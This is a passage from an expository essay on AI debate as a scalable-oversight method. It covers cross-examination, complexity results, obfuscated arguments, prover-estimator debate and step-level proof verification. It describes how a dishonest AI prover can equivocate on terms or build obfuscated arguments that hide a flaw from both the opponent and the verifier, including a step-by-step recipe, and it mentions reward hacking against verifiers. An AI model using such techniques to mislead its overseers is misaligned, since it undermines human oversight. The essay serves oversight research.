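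This assumes that the honest prover can predict how the copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by making both provers copies of the same model. But a dishonest prover then wants its answers to match those of its own copies, yet be unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where both members of a team must make the same move and can't agree on it in secret. They suspect that the game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

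### Commitments in older dialogue games

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogue games in which each speaker has a "commitment store", a running public list of what that speaker has asserted or conceded. The speaker need not believe the statements on the list, but the other side can point to a conflict between them and ask for an explanation or a retraction. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe compared games that let speakers retract commitments fairly easily with stricter ones. They also allowed for "dark-side" commitments, which a speaker has never stated but the dialogue can reveal.

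A record of the words alone would not have stopped the iceberg argument. The sentence "its displacement increases" would appear on the list once, and the prover could stand by it throughout while changing its meaning. Cross-examination also records what the prover means by the sentence. Like Walton and Krabbe's dialogues, it can bring out commitments the prover never stated, but it gets them from a speaker who doesn't know which answer would be convenient.

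### What the complexity results say

Complexity theory can be used to measure how much a verifier gains from each set of rules. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which questions the program could settle if both provers played perfectly.

Without cross-examination, debate can settle the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about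 a single number, which the verifier can test. Ambiguity causes no trouble here because every intermediate claim is a count, which is short enough to state exactly.

Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. For instance, a short program might describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and the question might be whether three colours are enough to colour it so that no neighbours match. The colouring would be too long to write out, so in an ordinary debate a dishonest prover could claim that one exists and make up the colours as the questions came. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask separate copies of the prover for the colours of two neighbouring countries. If no valid colouring exists, every fixed set of answers gives some pair of neighbours the same colour,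 and a perfect opponent can pick that pair. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be larger.

Both results assume that the provers have unlimited computing power. A later post by Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, concludes that if the provers can only do a polynomial amount of work, the verifier can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are claims with a polynomial-length proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time using random choices. This rules out the exponentially long arguments that made NEXP attractive. In practice, an honest prover with limited resources may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to show where, and cross-examination doesn't help it search for the flaw.

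*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed the assumption for the honest side. In its protocols, an honest prover wins with a polynomial amount of work even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. The protocols cover a narrower range of questions, because people must be able to check the full argument, given enough time.

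This line of work also uses "cross-examination" in a different sense. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one prover writes down every step of a computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the verifier checks only that place. For a computation with about a million logic gates, the verifier has to read at most 23 bits. The verifier doesn't have to interpret the steps, because the rules fix in advance what each gate does. Equivocation is a problem for arguments in ordinary language, and these theorems assume it doesn't occur. Even formal rules leave a prover some choice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows this for a protocol in which several slightly different reports are all accurate enough to win.

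### Trials with people and with language models

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples. They do not report how often verifiers were right with and without it, or whether the debates reached the 90 per cent target.

Human trials can only approximate cross-examination, since nobody can save a copy of a person. One version relies on good faith. If a prover gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the debate goes back to that statement and continues from there with the answer fixed. In another version, each prover has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the prover's place. This rewards provers for writing down what they mean when they make a statement.

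The team also found that ambiguity in the physics questions themselves sometimes left the provers unsure which answer was correct. They brought in a "question-definer", who explained what the question meant but did not see the debate. This prevents a prover from changing the question, but the prover can still shift the meaning of terms in its own argument.

Cross-examination suits language models better than people. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that developers can question an independent copy of a model by running it again or by removing earlier messages of the debate from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. This makes the method easy to try, but the published experiments have mostly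 tested parts of it.

Researchers have also tested whether questions can reveal inconsistency outside a debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another about a factual claim, usually with six or seven questions, and then judged whether the claim was true. It rephrased the claim or asked about things that had to be true if the claim was. When the method failed, the questioned model had usually given more false information, possibly because it had learned a set of false facts that were consistent with each other. A later system, *Cross-Examiner* (2025), turns a model's explanation of an answer into yes-or-no questions. It works out which replies would be consistent with the explanation and compares them with the model's actual replies.

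The failures in *LM vs LM* show why the opponent matters. An examiner that only looks for contradictions can't expose a false claim defended with consistent answers. In a debate, consistency is useful because it gives the honest prover a fixed claim to attack, but the honest prover still has to know what is wrong with that claim.

Other researchers have tested debate without questioning earlier copies. In the human trials of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), provers wrote free text with quotations from a source, and verifiers could ask questions between turns. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate worked with skilled human provers but not with GPT-4 in their place. Newer models do better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate about code, logic and mathematics improved on one-sided advice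 when the verifier was above a certain level of ability. One successful pairing had Claude Opus 4.6 as the provers and Opus 4.5 as the verifier.

Training gives provers a stronger incentive to exploit a verifier's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training a single model on a verifier's scores with training through debate, using mathematics problems and a language model as the verifier. Single-model training led to reward hacking, where a model earns higher scores without solving the task correctly, and debate training reduced it. Researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems, but mathematical terms are unusually precise, so the result provides little evidence about provers that exploit vague language.

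*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave its provers two opposing statements and three rounds to argue for them. It instructed them to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and never to abandon their assigned statement. Fixing the statements in advance prevents either side from redefining what the debate is about, but the provers can still shift the meaning of terms they introduce along the way, which is where the iceberg argument went wrong.

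None of these experiments combines a prover that deliberately equivocates, recursion on one disputed claim, and an earlier copy of the prover that doesn't know which claim is in dispute. A direct test would have a model defend a false answer using an ambiguous key term. It would compare how often verifiers accept the answer when the opponent can question an earlier copy, when the opponent can question only the current prover, and when the opponent can't ask anything. The test would also have to count the honest arguments that lose because two copies phrased the same meaning differently.

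## What if the argument is too long for anyone to find the flaw?

Cross-examination holds a prover to one meaning, but the prover's opponent still has to know which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates after new rules had reduced evasion and ambiguity. A dishonest prover could often build a long argument with a few bad steps that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Irving and others had warned several years earlier that playing a debate perfectly might take more computation than any real system has. The new finding was that people could build obfuscated arguments in everyday language, and that these were hard to tell apart from honest ones.

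### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding those two primes. A smaller number, 91, shows how. If 91 were prime, a theorem of Fermat's guarantees that dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

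Suppose two provers debate whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest prover runs a test of this kind and defends the test in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test correctly identifies numbers that aren't prime. The dishonest prover picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

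The claims only need to cover numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor in that range. The dishonest prover chooses X so that the factor is about equally likely to be above or below X.

The honest prover knows that one of the claims is false but can't tell which. If it could reliably tell, it could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand answers. It can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest prover can make the same objection to the honest proof.

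Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest prover could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is some evidence that it has none, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is hardly evidence of anything. A verifier could learn to distrust arguments that depend on hopeless searches.

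### What spot checks can catch

If the provers can't locate the flaw, the verifier could check some steps at random. When k of an argument's n steps are flawed and the verifier checks m of them, the chance that every check misses is about (1 − k/n)ᵐ. For an argument of 10,000 steps and 100 checks, this gives:

| Flawed steps | Chance that 100 checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% |
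| 100 | 36.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single flaw in a 10,000-step argument, the verifier would have to check 9,500 steps. Checking 100 steps without finding an error is also very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the verifier starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, those 100 checks raise the chance that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 50.25 per cent.

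The verifier's mistakes do even more harm here than in the review of the conference schedule. A verifier who misjudges one step in a hundred will flag about 100 steps in a sound argument of this length and about 101 in one with a single flaw.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw from both sides

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building these arguments. The dishonest prover looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the prover's answer were right, and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest prover would say. The prover asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, the prover either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

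An example in formal logic shows why nobody needs to know where the flaw is. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that neither side can settle. The prover claims "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false: "A" if A is false, or "A implies F" if A is true.

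The prover then takes two more unsettled statements, B and C, and splits each claim again. It supports A with "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". It supports "A implies F" in the same way, using C. Only one of the four new claims is false:

| What happens to be the case | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
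| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each further round doubles the number of claims at the bottom, but still only one of them is false. After fourteen rounds there are 16,384 claims at the bottom, and every claim above them follows correctly from the two below it.

### Why honest arguments look the same

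The physics debates are a better illustration than RSA-2048 because the dishonest arguments don't stand out. Barnes and Christiano wrote such arguments for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and it seemed they could find it only by checking every claim.

A rule against long arguments in which every step has to hold could also exclude honest arguments, because the honest arguments about physics were long too. Two of them already contained around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. By that stage, the two sides barely disagreed about any single claim, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. A verifier often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest prover.

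A verifier might instead distrust arguments that don't match the prover's real reasons for its belief, but it would then distrust some honest provers too. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see the answer quickly, but has to build a quite different argument for someone who hasn't. The physicist may also sense that the opponent has set up the problem in a needlessly messy way, but find this hard to prove to a layperson.

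The evidence comes from a handful of examples. In the discussion below the post, a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was "Not systematically". So we know from the trees that these people got stuck, but we don't know how often a new expert would.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a verifier can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it if it were flawed. An argument can meet this condition by being short enough to search, or by tolerating a few mistakes, so that its conclusion can be false only if many steps are wrong. For example, suppose the conclusion of a 10,000-step argument can be false only if at least 500 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking 100 random steps is almost certain to find an error.

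### Rebuttals that exist but can't be found

A perfect rebuttal to the false argument about RSA-2048 would fit on one page, because it would only need to give the two prime factors, which anyone could check by multiplying them. Debate therefore requires that someone be able to find a good rebuttal, not just that one exists.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows a person what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. Demski's reason is that it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad if nobody could explain why.

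Demski uses this assumption to design a game in which two provers take turns. A prover gains one point for a rebuttal that convinces the verifier, loses two if the other side then rebuts it convincingly, and loses nothing more by conceding. A prover should therefore concede if it thinks the other side has a more than 50% chance of rebutting its next statement. In Demski's example, one AI system advises someone to spend $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten.

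Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that the assumption covers bad arguments but leaves open whether good arguments also have convincing rebuttals. If they do, every statement in the game has a convincing rebuttal, and the provers can't tell from their scores which statements are honest. No scoring rule based on the verifier's reactions could then make honesty the only stable strategy. Shah thought debate has to assume that sometimes there is no convincing dishonest reply.

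Demski accepted this point about scoring but preferred the weaker assumption that honest rebuttals might be easier to find than false ones, even if a clever enough opponent might always be able to find a false one. Training could then reach honest play first. Obfuscated arguments are a counterexample, because an honest rebuttal has to identify the bad step, which may be too hard for either prover to find, while a dishonest reply to a sound argument only has to claim that some step is bad.

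### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is to make the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs at most about T log T units of work, only slightly more than it takes to produce the argument. The honest side can read every step and predict how a person would judge it, so it can find the bad one. A dishonest prover that tried to show RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor would have to write out a search through about 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

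The protocol also has a version for steps on which people disagree. Suppose a prover is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. The prover must estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If the opponent disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to the estimate.

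The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in these estimates can change the final answer. K is low for an average of many yes-or-no answers, because one wrong answer hardly moves the average, and high for whether the number of yeses is odd or even, because one wrong answer reverses the result. Even with K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem is about how the number of ratings grows, so a practical version would need a far smaller constant in the formula.

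The main restriction is that someone has to be able to write the full argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) consider AI systems that have learned shortcuts in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. The prover would have far less to write if it gave only its own 1,000 steps, let the opponent dispute one, and explained that one, for a total of 2,000. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because the prover can include steps whose truth neither side knows, and the opponent can't tell which to dispute.

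### Testing the prover on a similar problem

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also contains a possible remedy. A prover that claims to know that certain ranges contain no factor of RSA-2048 is in effect claiming that it can answer such questions, and the opponent can test this. The opponent multiplies two new primes and asks a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate whether a given range contains a factor of the product. The opponent knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy fails, the debate can continue on the new problem, where the opponent can win. If the copy succeeds, the opponent still has to choose a step of the original argument.

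This only works if the opponent can make up problems with known answers, and if the prover can't tell them from the real ones. Neither condition always holds. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any text into a short string in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. In one well-known type of puzzle, the solver gets a random text and has to find an addition that makes the hash equal a fixed target. Making up such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. If the target can vary, it becomes easy, because the opponent can choose the addition first and then compute the target.

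A commenter asked why the copy couldn't reply that it doesn't know, since the prover might know the factors of the original number but not those of the new one. Brown-Cohen and Irving agreed that they would need a guarantee that the two problems are similarly hard, and said they didn't know how to state one usefully. They added that they had a better protocol on the way.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

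Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced that protocol in June 2025. Its full treatment, in a corrected version from July 2026, is by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The opponent no longer has to point to a flaw. It acts as an estimator, which gives probabilities for the parts of the argument, and the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

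1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small payment if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they are related (for instance, that exactly one is false).
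4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the parts support the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one part, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats.
6. At the end, a person judges the last claim. The prover gains or loses according to the gap between this verdict and the estimator's probability.

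The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so the human verdict at the end counts most.

For example, suppose the claim is that a number is prime, and each of its ten parts is that a particular range contains no factor of the number. The claim holds only if all ten parts are true. There is one split before the human verdict, and ρ is 10. One range does contain a factor, but nobody knows which. The estimator runs a quick primality test and gives the claim a probability of 0. It gives each part a probability of 0.9 and adds that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

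The prover then picks a range and predicts that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten it is right and gains 0.1, but the tenth time it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The table compares this with the other possibilities.

| Situation | Probability of claim | Probability of each part | Payment for the answer | Average payment after human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim false, prover defends it | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
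| Claim false, prover admits it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Claim true, estimator agrees | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Claim true, estimator denies it | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The prover does better when it admits that a false claim is false, and the estimator does better when it agrees with a true one. A prover that could identify the bad range would gain 0.9 by predicting that the estimator's probability for it was too high. But the protocol assumes that the estimator can use the same abilities as the prover, in which case it would already have given that range a low probability.

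### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove both completeness and soundness. The completeness result assumes that the prover can answer every part of its argument and that the argument is stable, a condition explained below. Each assumption may fail for at most a share γ of questions. Then, for at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest prover earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over d rounds, whatever the estimator does.

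Soundness means that for any prover that answers a share P of questions correctly, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η can be as small as we like. A prover that answers only 60 per cent of questions correctly would then get at most about 60 per cent of the honest prover's reward.

A smaller margin η requires a larger estimator. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2³𐞥/η², where q is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, the factor 2³𐞥 is about a billion, so each split must have few parts. The margin also has to be well below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers.

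The proof builds the estimator by repeated correction. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, looks for a way the prover could tell them from the truth, adjusts them, and repeats until the prover can no longer tell the difference. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the procedure can't be run in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training still has to find one.

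### Why the argument has to be stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts have a limited effect on its conclusion. More precisely, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong. If the errors fall on a random quarter of the supporting studies, each has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all 1,000 of its parts to be true, one error is enough to overturn it. When that error falls on a random part, each part has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

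Without stability, a dishonest estimator could deny a true claim with almost no penalty by spreading its doubt over the 1,000 parts, so that it is wrong by only 0.001 about each. An honest prover's reward for exposing the error would be just 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from the zero that a dishonest prover would get.

Only completeness requires stability. If a dishonest prover splits its claim in an unstable way, the estimator can still spread its doubt over the parts and keep the prover from gaining by it. The protocol is therefore safe for unstable arguments, but it will reject some conclusions that both sides know are true.

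The protocol works poorly for long mathematical proofs. If every step is necessary and each round splits the proof in half, ρ is 2, and a proof with n steps takes about log₂ n rounds. The reward for honesty then shrinks to about 1/n, so the protocol has no real advantage over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could instead support mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

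The original definition of stability wrongly used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one part given the answers to others, and this led to an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, corrected the definition and joined the paper as authors.

### Does this solve the original problem?

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. The original problem was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Nobody had doubted that a verifier could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

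Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether the result might still be significant for people who hadn't realised that obfuscation need only threaten completeness. This seems fair, because the theorem shows that an honest opponent can avoid losing to an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. But Barnes's objection stands, because the honest physics arguments were long and depended on many steps, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that such arguments would win. The July 2026 version keeps its title, but the abstract now describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

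Barnes saw two remaining reasons for hope. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest provers can usually find a stable argument based on independent lines of evidence. She thought the honest provers in her own experiments might have done this more. Alternatively, a protocol might be able to detect when the provers understand an argument well enough to know where to look for a flaw. Unlike a search for factors, a primality test has this property, because mathematicians can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right.

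### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of stable arguments with a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into parts and states whether each is true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities it computes from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that part until a person can judge it.

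Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, when most do not. It must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support, so checking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result. The opponent might have to check all 50, so the rules let it reject the argument as too sensitive.

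Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 parts per split, three rounds and ρ equal to 4, the argument has 970,299 parts at the lowest level, but each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance. This guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate only offers a guarantee on average across questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

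Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about a step is to obtain or predict a human judgement of it. For an argument with 10,000 separate steps, all of them necessary, the opponent and verifier together need at least 9,000 judgements to be right 95 per cent of the time. Questioning the prover doesn't reduce this number. Overcoming this limit on spot checks therefore requires some other knowledge about where a flaw is likely to be, such as the understanding that Barnes described.

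### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The prover and the estimator both started as a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and larger models judged the final claims. The researchers updated the estimator in every training round and the prover in every fifth, because the theory calls for an estimator that adapts to the prover.

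Neither side clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and its probabilities did not become steadily more reliable. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover split its claim into parts that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave them probabilities close to 50 per cent.

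Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and they argue that the models' small size isn't the only cause. The experiment can't clearly separate these explanations, because models that can't split a claim sensibly never reach the situation the theorem describes. The debates were also short, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscation. They recommend training the estimator on a clean set of claims until its probabilities are reliable before testing it on long arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

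## What changes when every written step must name its premises and its justification?

In a debate, a flaw can stay hidden if neither side knows where to look for it. Another approach is to require the AI to state, for every step, which earlier claims it uses and why the new claim follows. The argument stays in ordinary language, but the verifier can check one step at a time without remembering everything that came before.

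### One argument under a loose rule and a strict rule

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem about a set of numbers, S. The solution first showed that S can't contain both a number and its negative, but a later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign.

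A shorter argument can make the same mistake. Suppose S is a finite set of whole numbers, and the prover has shown that S never contains both a number and its negative. It then writes, "S contains 3. By the earlier result, the other nonzero numbers in S are positive too, so the numbers in S add up to more than zero." If the only rule is that every step must give a reason, the verifier may well accept this, because the prover did prove the earlier result.

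A stricter rule makes the prover number its claims and list the ones each step uses. The verifier then judges each step from those claims alone.

| Claim | What it uses | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. S never contains both a number and its negative | earlier proof | yes |
| 2. S contains 3 | the problem | yes |
| 3. Every nonzero number in S is positive | claims 1 and 2 | no |
| 4. The numbers in S add up to more than zero | claims 2 and 3 | yes |

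The set {3, −5} fits claims 1 and 2 but not claim 3, and its sum is −2. The mistake is much easier to see when claim 1 has to appear in full beside the step that misuses it.

Claim 4 follows from claims 2 and 3, but claim 3 is false. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a step like claim 4 an accumulation error. To catch one, the verifier needs a record of which steps depend on which. Models identified errors in mathematics solutions 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they checked each step against its own premises.

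### From marking steps to listing premises

Early verifiers for AI-written mathematics often learned only from whether the final answer was right, so they could learn to approve bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example in which a model had to find the difference between the chances of two dice rolls. It calculated the chances as 1/3 and 1/12 instead of 1/2 and 1/4, but still got the correct difference of 1/4.

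Process supervision addresses this by having people mark every step of a solution and training the verifier to predict their marks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that this worked better than training on final answers, whatever the amount of training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8 per cent. But process supervision does not restrict what the prover writes, and the verifier is still a trained model whose mistakes a prover can exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection and prefers checks that a program can run.

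Ling and colleagues changed the format of the argument instead. They had found that when ChatGPT checked whole solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 98 per cent of the correct ones but caught only 4 per cent of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant statements were distracting it. In their format, called Natural Program, the model numbers the facts in the question and begins each step with the numbers of the statements that step uses. The verifier sees only that step and the statements it cites.

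The format doesn't require steps to list common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days. This saves a lot of tedious writing in school problems, but in research mathematics it is much harder to say what counts as common knowledge.

### How strict step-level verification works

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tackles this problem by making the verifier account for every statement that a step relies on. A language model splits a proof into small steps and rewrites each in more detail, keeping its conclusion and its line of reasoning. It sorts what the step needs into three groups:

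- **Local context:** assumptions, definitions and results from the proof itself, provided they still apply at that point. An assumption made for one case, for example, ends with that case.
- **Outside results:** nontrivial statements from the literature or from the shared knowledge of a field.
- **Background theory:** trivial facts and rules, such as those of basic arithmetic.

Sun illustrates this with the classic proof that √2 is irrational. One step is that a is even because a² is even. The local context is the stated premise that a² is even and the unstated premise that a is an integer. The outside result is that an integer with an even square is even. The unstated premise is needed because √2 also has an even square but is not even.

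For every outside result, the verifier must write down the exact statement it uses, prove it or cite a precise source, and explain why it applies. It may not accept a statement just because it looks standard. This rule targets the smuggled premises that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found in AI-written proofs.

These rules apply to the verifier's notes, so the prover can still write free-form prose. The verifier might repair a bad step while expanding it, so Sun's instructions forbid replacing the original inference with a different proof.

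Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the expanded version is complete and every outside result has support. It becomes "flawed" only if the verifier can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem used where its conditions don't hold. If the verifier can't justify a step but finds no specific fault, the step stays open. The verifier can also split an open step into smaller ones.

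Before rejecting a proof because of a flawed step, the verifier goes through a confirmation phase. It looks again at whether the fault is a real mathematical error or only a matter of wording or an unstated convention. If the fault isn't real, the step becomes open again. The process ends in one of three ways:

1. The verifier accepts the proof because every step is verified.
2. It rejects the proof because it has confirmed a flaw.
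3. It rejects the proof because five attempts in a row have neither verified an open step nor split one.

The confirmation phase therefore protects a sound step from being called false, but the proof is still rejected unless someone justifies the step. Steps the verifier has already approved get no similar second check, and no program checks that the cited sources support what the verifier takes from them.

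### The test on 21 proofs

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof questions. Experts had found fatal errors in ten and judged the other eleven sound. All the methods in the table used GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the verifier also identified a step that was actually wrong.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Total correct (of 21) |
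|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, standard prompt | 7.67 | 8.33 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt in a coding agent | 8 | 7.33 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, without the rules on premises | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level verification | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Reading the whole proof, one of the simpler methods, caught about eight of the ten flawed proofs, so Sun's statement that these methods "entirely failed to detect embedded flawed statements" is harsher than the results support. The statement does fit one proof, 7A, which all three simpler methods repeatedly accepted. Its fatal step applies a multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, to infinite spaces where the rule doesn't hold in general. GPT-5.4 lacked the subject knowledge to recognise the error, and the rest of the proof looked rigorous.

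Compared with sentence-by-sentence reading, the full set of rules caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more sound one, so the number of correct judgments was the same. Much of the advantage over whole-proof reading may therefore come from going through the text slowly. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini was trained on First Proof material, which is possible because the material is public. Still, this result makes it harder to argue that the step rules are necessary.

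The test included only ten flawed proofs, so even though all ten were caught, the actual rate of accepting flawed proofs could be as high as about 26 per cent. Repeating the test three times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the proofs were the same each time.

In a further test, the method accepted a flawed proof once in ten runs. Sun had shortened 7A to its first argument and added an assumption whose absence might have distracted the verifier. In the run that accepted the proof, the verifier marked the bad step as verified without checking it carefully. Not all the rejections were well founded either. The verifier objected that the bad step contradicted earlier statements, but this was a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

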